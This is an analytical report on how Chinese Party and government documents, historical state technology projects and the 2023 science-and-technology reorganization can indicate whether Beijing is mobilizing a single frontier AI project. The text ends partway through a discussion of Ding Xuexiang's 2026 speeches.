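# Chinese policy documents and institutional reorganizations as indicators of AI mobilization

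## How Chinese Party and government documents work, and what a single AI project would be

The Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese government steer the country largely through written directives. Higher bodies issue decisions, plans, opinions, notices and budgets, and lower bodies interpret and act on them. Many of these texts are public, so analysts outside China study them, along with the creation and merger of official bodies, for signs of mobilization, in which the state directs money, organizations and people toward a goal.

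AI mobilization could mean that the state pushes hospitals, factories and county governments to use AI, which is diffusion, or that it gathers chips, engineers and money into one project to train the most capable model anyone has built. Much of the official vocabulary fits both. To tell them apart, a reader has to know who issued a text, how binding it is, and what a single project would look like.

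### The Party above the government

China has a Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and the Party hierarchy ranks higher. The seven-member Politburo Standing Committee is the inner circle of the Politburo, which has roughly 25 members. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Appendix A* places the Central Committee, which has several hundred members, just below the Politburo. The Central Committee's full meetings are called plenums. A Party congress sets the general line every five years.

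The premier chairs the State Council, China's cabinet. Its ministries include the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which handles planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System* (2012) describes how the Party leaves daily administration to the State Council and how leaders and institutions compete for influence at every level of the system.

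The Party has since taken some of that administration back. The Washington think tank CSIS describes the restructuring of 2018 as a significant shift of authority from the State Council to the Party. One of the main ways the Party exercises this authority is through central commissions, Party bodies that set policy for a whole field and direct the ministries in it. Asia Times reported that a central commission on reform, which Party leader Xi Jinping chairs, approved a document on concentrating national resources to develop high technology. The Central Science and Technology Commission dates from 2023, and IGCC (2025), a University of California institute, sees it as a return to the Party-led science system of the Cold War. A ministry mostly cannot give orders to other ministries, so a project that needed chips and engineers from several of them would need backing at the level of a central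 commission.

### From a speech to a budget line

In the standard sequence, a leader sets a goal in a speech, the Central Committee writes it into a decision, and a five-year plan sets a time frame and sometimes a numerical target. The State Council then issues opinions (yijian), which set direction and assign tasks. Ministries follow with implementation plans, provinces write their own versions, and finance departments fund some of the work. *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains that each level adds interpretation and detail. The State Council text alone therefore shows a policy's direction but little of what the government has committed to it.

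Top-level documents take a long time to draft. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, describes the process using the account of Wu Guoguang, a scholar who once took part in it. The leadership picks a team and gives it guidance, the team does research and writes, officials comment through long rounds of revision, and a political body, typically the Politburo, approves the result. The report to a Party congress takes about a year and attracts several thousand suggested changes. Many people therefore had the chance to remove any phrase that remains in the final text.

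In practice, the steps often happen out of order. A 2013 textbook by Chinese military scholars set the air force the goal of becoming "world-class". Xi announced the goal of a "world-class military" early in 2016, and it entered the Party congress report the following year. Wang thinks the phrase very likely began with the air force researchers. A speech can also follow a plan. A Japanese-language study by 孟 and 潘 shows that when Xi called for concentrating national resources on core technologies in May 2021, he used nearly the same words as the Fourteenth Five-Year Plan, which the legislature had approved two months earlier. The first public use of a phrase is therefore a poor guide to when the leadership made its decision.

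Secrecy widens the gap between what officials decide and what they publish. Wang distinguishes between a classified channel, an internal (neibu) channel where officials may argue, and an open channel that carries settled positions. He leaves the classified channel out of his analysis because open sources contain so little about it. A decision to start an AI project with military value could stay in that channel for a long time.

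### How far each document binds

A document's political force can differ from its legal force. Sun and colleagues rank national laws highest, followed by administrative regulations and then ministerial rules. Wang finds the greatest policymaking authority in texts that the leadership approves collectively, such as congress reports, plenum communiqués and five-year plans. Courts don't enforce congress reports, but officials who ignore them risk their careers. The table runs roughly from the most to the least authoritative, except that the budget is last because it comes at the end of the sequence.

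| Document | Issuer | Force | Usual contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress report or plenum decision | Party congress or Central Committee | Highest political authority | Direction and set phrases; rarely a lead body, almost never a sum |
| Law or administrative regulation | National People's Congress; State Council | Legally binding | Powers, duties and penalties; seldom a technical target |
| Five-year plan | State Council drafts, National People's Congress approves | Commits the government; some targets are compulsory, others only expected | Targets for the period and lists of major projects; no annual budget |
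| Opinions | State Council, sometimes with the Central Committee | Guidance with strong political weight | Dated targets, tasks, sometimes a coordinating ministry; money usually comes later |
| Ministry plan, notice or rule | One or more ministries | Binds offices below; formal rules also have legal force | Named departments, deadlines, numbers of pilot sites, sometimes a funding channel |
| Provincial plan | Provincial government | Binds offices in the province | Local targets and subsidies, often with sums |
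| Budget | Finance authorities draft, people's congress approves | Legal authority to spend | Sums under broad headings, with little on purpose |

A document's wording matters as much as its rank, and it changes from one paragraph to the next. Sun and colleagues sort the paragraphs of central directives into five groups, which forbid, authorize, urge flexible experiment, leave the matter ambiguous, or command under pressure. Their model command sets a target that officials must reach by any means and that will count in their performance reviews. In their model authorization, the government "encourages" and "supports" something. Brookings' *China’s Central Government Seeks to Rein in Regulatory Documents* similarly distinguishes "must" from "should", which is more typical of policy documents. A paragraph that encourages AI laboratories to cooperate permits them to do so without taking anything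 away from them.

What a target measures also matters. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the opinions behind the AI Plus programme, went to every province and ministry with a target of over 70 percent uptake of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, which measures diffusion. Besides the usual checks of issuer, number and date, teaching slides from the University of Würzburg suggest checking whether other documents refer to the text. If none do after a year or two, the directive has probably had little effect.

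### Set phrases and how to over-read them

The Party expresses its judgments in formulations (tifa), set phrases that officials repeat word for word, partly to show loyalty. Wang gives four marks of a real formulation: Party media repeat it exactly, it traces back to a leader or a leading body, it appears in Party documents, and it often joins two aims that are in tension. Wang does not list frequency as a mark. Even a one-word change can be significant. In 2013 the leadership changed the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", and Party outlets then explained what the new adjective meant for reform.

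Watching for such edits produces false alarms. In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang left "peaceful reunification" with Taiwan out of his annual work report, and foreign media took the omission as a sign of a harder line. Days later the *People's Daily* carried Xi's call to promote "peaceful reunification" on its front page. China Media Project, a research group that studies Party language, pointed out that Li's report cited as its basis a 2022 "overall strategy" on Taiwan, which already contained both that phrase and language harsher than anything in the report. The foreign media had compared the report with the previous year's without checking the strategy that governed both.

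Some omissions are meaningful. "Political reform" appeared in every Party congress report from 1987 to 2017 but not in the 2022 report, and China Media Project's *Buzzword Babble* (2022) treats this as a real retreat. That inference is much stronger than one from a single work report, because it draws on thirty years of consistent use in the Party's most authoritative type of report.

### The whole-nation system

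The key term for a possible AI project is the whole-nation system (juguo tizhi), the Party's name for concentrating national resources on a chosen technological goal. Its model is the nuclear weapons and missile effort of the Mao years, as Groenewegen-Lau (2024) explains in *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*. 李 and 虞 (2023), of Fudan University, write in *新型举国体制建设中如何借鉴发达国家经验* that the old projects shared a single clear goal, a responsible person or organization, and resources that were not limited by economic cost.

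The current form of the phrase adds "new-type", and it predates Xi's leadership of the Party, which began in late 2012. The science and technology plan for 2011–2015, *国家“十二五”科学和技术发展规划*, already called for a "new-type whole-nation system" under a market economy in its chapter on major national projects. The Central Committee used the phrase at a plenum in 2015 and again in 2019, when it tied the system to "key core technologies", and the phrase reached the congress report in 2022. Johnson's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* credits the first formal statement to Xi's leadership and dates the modern framing to about 2019, but the Committee was promoting an existing phrase that year.

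The "new-type" label also reflects a change in substance. 李 and 虞 write that under the new version, potential economic value is often a standard for allocating resources. Johnson describes companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC working on state missions alongside laboratories and universities, with market incentives still operating. The design also includes competition. Groenewegen-Lau compares the arrangement to China's Olympic programme, where local contests lead to a national selection and the state leaves the daily running to trusted partners.

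The phrase also does not imply a short list of goals. In 2024, Groenewegen-Lau found no public evidence of a shortlist of technologies on which Beijing was concentrating resources, and no list of who was in charge of each technology. The scholars he cites counted around 50 priority technologies, which he considers too many to concentrate resources effectively. In 2025, the Central Committee's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" under the whole-nation system and named six fields, from integrated circuits to biomanufacturing. AI is not among the six, but the list ends in "etc.", as shown in the passage that *如何发挥新型举国体制优势*, by 王, 吴 and colleagues, discusses. The sentence does not support conclusions about AI based on either the omission or the "etc."

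### Four tests of a single frontier project

A single frontier project means one state-designated effort to train the most capable AI model, with authority over resources from several organizations. An effort has to pass four tests to count as such a project rather than ordinary promotion of AI.

A single AI project needs one accountable lead, a named person or body that answers to the leadership for whether the model gets built. A ministry that "coordinates" does not qualify, because every participant can do its assigned part without the model being built. Chinese programmes do have a way to assign this kind of responsibility. 王 and colleagues describe space science missions that put a chief scientist alongside two heads of engineering.

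A single AI project needs a budget line or fund that nobody else can draw on and that does not depend on commercial returns. A larger national science budget would not count, nor would a state fund that buys shares in dozens of AI companies.

The lead must also have authority to reassign compute and staff. It could order a university, state laboratory or private company to hand over chips or release engineers, even if the owner objected. This power matters more in China than it might elsewhere, since a very large training run would probably have to take chips from existing users while they stay scarce. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes Chinese companies rationing computing power because American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips.

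Finally, laboratories have to stop competing, at least on frontier models. The other leading developers must either join the project or give up training rivals to its model, though teams inside the project could still try different designs. This is the strictest test and perhaps the least likely to be met, since even Chinese advocates of a stronger whole-nation system have doubts about full merger. 李 and 虞 want an independent, mission-driven body in charge, but they prefer a network, warning that folding many organizations into one giant creates insurmountable management problems. If a state laboratory had its own budget and could requisition chips while DeepSeek and Alibaba went on training their own leading models, that would be a major change in Chinese policy but still not a single frontier project.

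### Three arrangements that resemble one

Subsidies to many firms are the policy most often confused with a single project, because the sums are large and Beijing announces them. RAND lists an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups and vouchers that cut the price of computing. The recipients compete with one another and no official answers for any particular model, so adding money to such a scheme does not bring it closer to a single project.

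A shared computing utility resembles a single AI project in that its operators schedule chips belonging to many owners. China is building a national computing network to pool capacity across public and private data centres. Users of a utility choose what to run, whereas the lead of a single project would assign the machines to its own training run. If the network's operators gained the power to displace other users in favour of one designated model, the network would become part of such a project.

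The hardest case is a national champion that stays commercial. Huawei has state support and a clear chain of command, and officials treat its success as a national matter. But it also sells products and faces domestic rivals, some of which the state also supports. RAND notes that Beijing promotes both Huawei's MindSpore and Baidu's PaddlePaddle, two competing software frameworks for building AI models. Groenewegen-Lau adds that success in overseas markets, a commercial measure, makes a firm more worthy of government help. For such a company to lead a single frontier project, the state would have to give it money reserved for the model and command over other organizations' chips and engineers, and tell its rivals to stop competing.

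## What earlier state-run technology projects left in the record

China's central government has run technology projects before, and historians now know enough about several to compare what officials did with what they published at the time. The best known is "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the nuclear weapon, missile and satellite programme that began in the mid-1950s and put a satellite in orbit in 1970. The crewed space programme, which began in 1992, and the long effort to make advanced chips left larger public records.

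### The bomb and the special committee of 1962

The Party leadership decided in January 1955 to develop atomic energy, including a bomb, and that July it put three senior officials in charge. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor and a cyclotron for peaceful work. By mid-1959 Moscow was refusing technical help, and Premier Zhou Enlai passed on the leadership's decision to build a bomb from scratch within eight years. *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system* (Chen, 2025) reconstructs what followed, partly from the archives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

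The central leadership was already taking people from other organizations before the special committee existed. In January 1960 Deng Xiaoping, then the Party's general secretary, approved the transfer of 105 technical staff to the weapons team. According to Zhang Suochun's essay on the mathematician Qin Yuanxun, one of the 105, they had to report to a set place by a set date. In July 1961 the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee (1961) ordered other bodies to give the nuclear ministry 86 senior specialists, 14 factory and mine directors and Party secretaries, a shaft team from the Coal Ministry, and a trade-union sanatorium. The officials and specialists had to be in place before October.

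In 1962 the nuclear ministry proposed testing a bomb in 1964. Mao approved, and the Politburo created a special committee of fifteen to carry out the plan. Premier Zhou led it, with seven vice-premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank, including the head of the nuclear ministry. The committee could move people, materials and money as needed, and it checked whether ministries were doing their part. Much of this power came from its membership, since a ministry that wanted to keep its engineers would have had to refuse the premier and seven vice-premiers.

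The committee had little organization of its own, and the nuclear ministry and the research institutes did the work. Chen counts more than 30 Academy institutes working on over 300 assigned projects. The Institute of Atomic Energy alone sent 914 technical staff to other organizations between 1959 and July 1965. Work on nuclear power stations and on medical and farm uses of atomic energy stopped or shrank at once. Small atomic research units had sprung up during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial drive of 1958, and officials merged many of them into a few institutes.

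Very little of the nuclear weapons work was public. The science plan for 1956–1967 listed atomic energy first among its research priorities, but under the heading of "peaceful use", a phrase officials chose because the weapons work needed a public description. In 1958 the *People's Daily* ran an editorial calling for the country's atomic science to soar, and the Academy began to publish translated journals and books on reactors and nuclear fuel. A careful foreign reader would have seen broad promotion of atomic energy but nothing in print about a bomb.

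The texts that reveal a command structure were published thirty years after China's first nuclear test. In 1994, one issue of a Party history journal printed the 1961 transfer order, Zhou Enlai's 1955 speech on the need to master atomic energy (*Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting*), and his 1964 letter on preparations for the test (*Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al*). According to a book extract in ThePrint, an Indian news site, Zhou limited knowledge of the test's timing to eight people and gave the bomb the code name "Miss Qiu". Some of the record is still closed, and Chen could not establish why the Academy set up its own nuclear science committee in 1958 or exactly what it did.

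Foreign governments learned about the programme mostly by other means. In July 1963, American intelligence agencies wrote in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (1963) that they had considerable new information, mainly from photography, and that the Chinese effort had been more ambitious than they had thought. Burr (2014) points out in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* that China's progress surprised American analysts even though they had photographs.

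### The satellite before and after the committee took it up

China's satellite project shows how little a priority could achieve without a command body behind it. Mao announced in May 1958 that China would have a satellite, and the Academy of Sciences made it the top task for the year. But the Academy had few engineers and no large rockets, because the missile programme belonged to the military. *A Place for One's Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009), a study based on Chinese histories and interviews, reports that by early 1960 the Academy's team had launched a small research rocket to 8 kilometres, after fuelling it with a bicycle pump.

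In May 1965 the special committee put the satellite into the national plan. That autumn the army, the navy, several ministries and thirteen Academy institutes spent 42 days in a Beijing hotel dividing up the work. China's missile program had also advanced, and a successful medium-range test in 1964 had made a launch realistic. The committee could not shield the project from politics. During the Cultural Revolution the Academy's leading satellite scientist, Zhao Jiuzhang, lost his post, the military took over, and a new design chief simplified the satellite until it could do little more than broadcast a song.

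### Crewed spaceflight

The crewed space programme grew out of a letter that four weapons scientists sent to Deng in March 1986, asking for a national response to the American "Star Wars" missile defence plan. That autumn the leadership approved Plan 863, a high-technology programme covering seven fields with a budget of 10 billion yuan, about half of that year's defence budget. Two of the scientists explained their reasoning in the Academy's journal within months.

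The space part then stalled for more than five years while specialists argued over whether China should send people into space at all, and in what kind of vehicle. At a meeting in 1988 they scored a space shuttle at 84 points and a capsule at 83.69, but they later chose the capsule. On 21 September 1992 the Politburo Standing Committee approved the project, which became known as Project 921 after the date. The Central Committee put a new project office under the special committee that had overseen the bomb.

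Kulacki and Lewis describe a programme with several leaders, although it is often described as having one chief designer and a single line of command. A general served as general administrator, with a deputy who chased deadlines. Wang Yongzhi was chief designer of the programme, and Qi Faren was chief designer of the first five spacecraft. The administrators and designers were, however, jointly responsible for meeting a date, because the leadership expected a launch by 1999 at the latest. When the capsule fell eighteen months behind, the deputy administrator told the Shanghai engine builders that a delay would mean failing the Central Committee. They cut their testing short, and the first uncrewed capsule flew in November 1999.

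Within six weeks of the project's approval, a Hong Kong news agency quoted ministry sources on a crewed craft and a new launch centre near Jiuquan, although it called the craft a shuttle. The letters, the scoring and the quarrels over cost did not appear in Chinese histories until the 2000s, after the programme had mostly proved itself. Political authorities vet such histories, and Kulacki and Lewis warn that they are probably incomplete. The histories may also make the chain of command look neater than it was.

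### Chips: large public sums and one secret machine

The state's chip policy has left a far larger written record. The State Council's science plan for 2006–2020 announced sixteen "megaprojects", large research programmes with set goals. One covered processors and basic software, and another covered chip-making equipment and processes. The published list named only thirteen, including crewed spaceflight and lunar exploration, and ended with "etc.", so readers could tell that three projects were secret but not what they were. The equipment megaproject helped Chinese companies build competitive etching machines but did not produce a leading-edge lithography machine, the tool that prints circuits onto silicon.

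In 2014 the state added a national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund. Its three phases, from 2014, 2019 and 2024, had capital of roughly 139 billion, 204 billion and 344 billion yuan. The fund buys shares in many companies, including the chipmaker SMIC and the memory producer YMTC, as the later AI investment fund also does across its own field. By 2023 SMIC was making fairly advanced processors for Huawei phones, though it is hard to separate the fund's contribution from that of SMIC's other backers. The fund also had scandals, and in 2022 the Party's anti-corruption body began investigating its general manager. Nobody was responsible for delivering a particular chip or machine, and the companies continued to compete.

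A much more concentrated effort seems to have run alongside the fund. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former engineers of the Dutch company ASML built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, a type that only ASML sells. Recruits worked under false names. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The account rests largely on two unnamed people, and the Chinese authorities did not comment.

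The policy behind the secret laboratory was public. State media had named Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, as the man running the chip strategy, and the chip passages of the current five-year plan are public too. Reuters also found government documents listing signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan for overseas chip experts, a research institute's online advertisement for lithography researchers with "uncapped" salaries, and eight patent filings on EUV light sources in 18 months from a team that included a former ASML department head. None of this proves that the laboratory exists, but all of it was publicly available before the story came out.

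The table applies the four tests of a single project to these cases.

| Project | One accountable lead | Its own money | Authority over others' staff and equipment | Rivals stop competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, from 1962 | Yes, the special committee | Probably; the committee could direct funds | Yes, by order | Yes |
| Crewed spaceflight, from 1992 | Yes, though administrators and designers shared the job | Probably | In part; the military managed daily work | Yes, after the choice of a capsule |
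| Chip megaprojects and fund | No | No, many firms shared it | No | No |
| EUV machine | Ding for chip strategy; nobody publicly named for the machine | Unclear | In part; Huawei coordinates firms and institutes | Unclear |

The chip fund has the best-documented money but fails all four tests. The bomb project comes closest to passing them, though it published almost nothing about itself. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but a fund that buys shares leaves more of a public record than a weapons committee because it has to register companies and attract other investors.

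### Whether the old pattern would hold for AI

In the bomb, satellite and crewed space projects, a named body close to the top of the Party could overrule ministries. It is reasonable to expect such a body in a single frontier AI project, but some caution is needed because these projects succeeded and the Party later chose to celebrate them. A failed project with an equally strong committee might be missing from the histories.

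An AI command body would need leverage over private companies as well as power over ministries, because many of the best Chinese AI researchers, and many of the chips, are in those companies. In 1961 the Central Committee could move a shaft team from one ministry to another because the state employed everyone involved. With private companies, the state would have to use contracts, regulators or pressure on their owners. The Shenzhen laboratory suggests how that might work. Huawei, a company rather than a ministry, coordinates state institutes and other firms there, and the project attracted engineers with bonuses and housing subsidies. The state can still concentrate talent this way, but recruitment is slower than a transfer order and engineers can refuse.

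The bomb also shows why silence in public documents is weak evidence that no project exists. If a secret project would publish nothing, finding nothing is about as likely whether or not the project exists. Published enthusiasm for civilian uses does not rule out a secret project either, because "peaceful use" of atomic energy was both a real programme and a cover for the weapon. Silence is stronger evidence when a project would need public money or outside partners, and weaker when its main value would be military.

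AI could be even easier to hide. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 discussion of how Beijing might treat a Chinese model with very strong hacking abilities, points out that a model is easier to conceal than mines and factories. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used, and nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's total AI computing power. Photographs like those that helped American analysts in 1963 would therefore be less useful now.

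ChinaTalk describes China's leading AI researchers as a small, tightly knit circle, many of them with experience abroad, and sees the difficulty of hiding them as the main obstacle to a secret laboratory. Its contributors disagree about how much that matters. They considered a fictional scenario in which a private company has already built such a model before the state steps in. Their personal guesses at the chance that the state would keep the model to itself, with one company as its champion and rivals signing over computing power, were 10, 15, 20 and 45 percent. The contributor at 10 percent points to powerful open models that Chinese companies have recently released without close official scrutiny. Those at 15 and 20 percent think Beijing would doubt that the state could do better than private firms, while the one at 45 percent gives more weight to China's history of secret projects.

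Commercial competition makes a full merger of China's AI developers harder to conceal than the bomb program was. In 1962 China had no private nuclear companies whose customers would notice if they stopped work. If DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all stopped releasing new leading models within a few months, and their best-known researchers stopped publishing, outsiders would notice even if no directive were published. A smaller secret project that took some chips and a few dozen engineers but left the companies running could escape notice for years.

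## The 2023 reorganization and the bodies created since

In March 2023 the Party created a permanent body to oversee all of science and technology, with some of the reach the special committee had in the older projects. The same reform moved much of the science ministry's work elsewhere and created a data agency. In October 2026 the state added a data company. All of these bodies matter to AI, though none exists only for AI.

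### The plan of March 2023

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the government's part of the reorganization on 10 March 2023 (NPC Observer, 2023). Six days later, the Central Committee and the State Council released the full plan, *党和国家机构改革方案*, which also covered Party organs. The legislature did not vote on the Party's part, so the new Party bodies rest on the Party's authority rather than on a law.

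The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists five new Party bodies. Two deal with finance, and one each with social work, Hong Kong and Macao, and science and technology. The Party was tightening its hold on several fields at once, so the creation of a science commission is not in itself a sign of urgency about AI.

The Central Science and Technology Commission coordinates the national innovation system, deliberates on science strategy and policy, arranges the layout of the national laboratories, and coordinates military with civilian research. Most of its mandate uses weak verbs such as "coordinate" and "study", but the commission is also to "determine national strategic S&T tasks and major scientific research projects", so it can decide to establish a national project. The passage setting out this mandate does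 not give the commission its own money or the power to take chips or engineers from a company, and it does not name any technology.

The plan abolished four leading groups, which are committees of senior officials that decide policy in a particular area. The groups covered national laboratories, general science policy, reform of the research system, and the long-term science plan. An advisory commission of scientists now reports to the new body, which also leads the national ethics commission. Provincial Party committees set up their own versions of the new body. According to PolicyCN, the central changes were due by the end of 2023 and the provincial changes by the end of 2024.

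Qian (2023), in *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System*, places the commission at the top of science policymaking, where it reports directly to the Politburo and has jurisdiction over the Ministry of Science and Technology. This gives the Party a standing body that could direct an AI project without first creating a special committee like the one it set up in 1962.

### A science ministry with less to run

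The commission has no separate bureaucracy, so the restructured Ministry of Science and Technology serves as its office. The ministry gave up much of its own work at the same time, and *重新组建科学技术部* (People's Daily, 2023) lists where each responsibility went.

| What left the science ministry | Where it went |
|---|---|
| Planning for farm and rural technology, with the rural technology centre | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
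| Planning for science in social development | NDRC, the environment ministry, the health commission and others |
| Planning for high-tech industry; science parks; technology markets | MIIT |
| Recruitment of foreign experts | Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security |
| The biotechnology centre | National Health Commission |
| The high-technology research centre and the Agenda 21 centre | National Natural Science Foundation |

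The third row is the most important for AI. Planning for high-tech industry went to MIIT, while the science ministry kept basic research, the building of national laboratories and the national science megaprojects. If the state ever ran its own frontier training effort, it would probably start from the functions the ministry kept. The high-technology research centre moved to the National Natural Science Foundation, which the ministry still manages.

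Analysts disagreed at the time about whether the ministry had gained or lost power. CSET called it weakened, while Asia Society predicted a "leaner but more powerful" institution in *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States*. The official news agency, Xinhua, said in *China to restructure ministry in sci-tech self-reliance drive* (2023) that the ministry would play a bigger role in improving the system for mobilizing the nation behind technological breakthroughs. These judgments can be reconciled because the ministry runs fewer programmes than before, and whatever power it has gained comes from working for the commission.

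The Ministry of Science and Technology's structure has also become harder for outsiders to understand. The ministry's *Departments and Offices* (2018) listed departments by subject, including one for high and new technology and one for major projects. In the current *Departments and Offices* list, ten departments have only numbers, from I to X, so foreign readers can no longer tell from it which one handles AI, or whether a new one does. Chinese-language news provides some of the missing information. In March 2026, a deputy head of Department VII spoke at an AI industry forum that the ministry hosted. A Taiwanese report on the forum, 聯合新聞網's *AI大浪潮 大陸科技部官員：強化關鍵共性技術研發攻關* (2026), explained that his department works on turning research into products.

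### The National Data Administration

The reform also created the National Data Administration, which the NDRC manages. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) of the proposal, the agency took over duties from the NDRC and the office of the Party's cybersecurity commission, which is also the cyberspace regulator. The office handed over drafting the "Digital China" programme, coordinating smart cities, and sharing important information resources across departments. The NDRC transferred its work on the digital economy, big data strategy, the rules for treating data as an economic input, and the layout of digital infrastructure. This infrastructure includes the data centres of the national computing network. The agency opened on 25 October 2023, according to Xinhua's *China inaugurates national data administration* (2023).

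The cyberspace regulator kept responsibility for data security. An official explanation attached to the proposal said the existing arrangements for data security and the supervision of industrial data would stay broadly stable. The China Project's *China's new National Data Bureau* presents the change as a check on a regulator whose reach had spread well beyond online content and cybersecurity.

The reform put the planning of training data and computing infrastructure, two of the main inputs to a large AI model, under the NDRC rather than the new commission or its office. The leadership would have had a reason to choose the commission or its office if it had designed the reorganization around a single AI project. However, a commission with enough political weight could still give instructions to the NDRC.

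### What outsiders know about the commission

For fifteen months the Party did not say who led the commission. Asia Society presumed in 2023 that it would be Xi. In June 2024, Xinhua identified Ding Xuexiang as the director in a routine news report, *Senior Chinese official urges promotion of sci-tech advancement* (2024). Ding, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, studied mechanical engineering and spent more than fifteen years at a materials research institute in Shanghai.

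Two of the scholars quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body* took Ding's appointment as a sign of the commission's strength. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society called it "delegated centralisation", in which Xi keeps his authority while handing more policymaking to trusted aides. Xie Maosong of Tsinghua University pointed out that responsibility for science policy had moved up from Liu He, a vice premier, to a member of the Standing Committee. The fact that Xi does not chair the commission is not much evidence that it ranks below those he does chair, since Premier Zhou Enlai, not Mao, chaired the special committee of 1962.

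Most of what outsiders know about the commission's work comes from *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (Goodrich 2024), which draws on scattered remarks by ministries, provinces and local newspapers. The Party has not published a membership list, but the Ministry of Natural Resources revealed that it has a seat, from which Goodrich infers that the other members are ministers with some connection to science. The commission seems to have full members and a smaller standing group, so some business can proceed with only a few members present. A Beijing city report mentioned that the commission had met at least three times by January 2024, roughly once a quarter.

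The commission's office, inside the science ministry, handles daily business. It approves new state laboratories, including one in Xinjiang for drilling very deep oil wells, receives twice-yearly reports from the ministries on their research projects, and reviews a national research programme with the Ministry of Finance. The commission itself approved rules on how central money supports local science. In November 2023 it also issued a regional plan, which outsiders learned of from a Xi'an news outlet. The plan made Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong Greater Bay Area international innovation centres, with a second tier of Chengdu-Chongqing, Wuhan and Xi'an.

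The commission has also used its power to choose projects, approving a national megaproject on exploring and mining the deep earth that was not on the original list. The public learned of it from the geological survey agency. An AI project run as openly would probably have left similar traces, because large civilian projects involve agencies that have their own websites and want credit for their part. In September 2024 Goodrich found almost no public reference linking the commission to AI or semiconductors, though he thought it was almost certainly working on both behind closed doors. His survey is two years old, and Ding's role in chip strategy has since become public.

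The science plan published in 2006 showed how many megaprojects were secret. Its successor, for 2021–2035, is not public, and neither is the science plan that accompanied the Fourteenth Five-Year Plan, so analysts now have less to work with in this respect. Goodrich doubts that either plan will ever be published.

### Whether the reform centralizes AI planning

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, makes the fullest case that the Party treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a top-priority project within an increasingly centralized planning apparatus. AGI usually means a system that can match people across most mental work. Johnson starts from the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which already included general AI models among its research aims. Xi then led Politburo study sessions on AI in 2018 and April 2025, cities and provinces wrote their own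 AGI programmes from 2020, and national industrial policy took up general models in 2025. Johnson concludes that Beijing has tied frontier research and wide deployment into "a single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power".

Johnson's evidence of ambition is good, and shows that senior leaders care about frontier models and do not regard AI only as a tool for factories. It is much weaker as evidence of a single command. The documents he cites come from the State Council, MIIT, the city governments of Beijing and Shanghai, and provinces such as Anhui, and the Central Science and Technology Commission plays no part in his account. His examples include a contest in Inner Mongolia that drew more than 120 companies and one in Anhui that had over 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who moved to the province. These programmes spread money over many competitors. Johnson's "single" project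 is the sum of all these policies, not one training effort with one accountable lead. He also predicts more prescriptive targets for computing power and model capability, which can be checked against later documents.

The reply is that AI policy remains divided. Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, consider most of the reform a reasonable attempt to limit the costs of running science by campaign. They expect conflicts between agencies to continue in different places. The record since then mostly supports them:

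- The NDRC has data and computing infrastructure through the National Data Administration, and it still appears to control large scientific facilities.
- MIIT has high-tech industry. At a meeting in June 2025 it told its own units to plan the layout of both general and industry-specific models, a task one might have expected a central AI command to keep for itself.
- The science ministry has basic research and the national laboratories.
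- The cyberspace regulator has online content and data security.

Several agencies can share responsibility for a single document on data. For example, the NDRC, the National Data Administration and MIIT jointly issued the *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (CSET, 2025), dated December 31, 2024.

But a divided bureaucracy does not rule out a central project, since the nuclear programme also drew on many ministries. Joint documents and overlapping duties show how ordinary AI policy works, and they would probably look much the same if a central project existed above them. Evidence that the commission had applied its power to "determine" projects to a frontier model would settle the matter, but none of these sources presents any.

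### Ding's speeches in 2026

As the commission's director, Ding would be a natural person to announce an AI project, so his speeches are worth checking. In January 2026 he addressed a national science conference. According to the summary in Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026), he called for stronger basic research, a leading role for companies in innovation, and more scientists and engineers. The summary mentions no AI project.

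Ding gave a speech on AI on 29 April at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou. He said China's AI must follow "the path of independent innovation" to withstand containment, and he called for breakthroughs in core technology along the whole chain. The phrase "at all costs" in the headline of Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) is the consultancy's wording, not Ding's.

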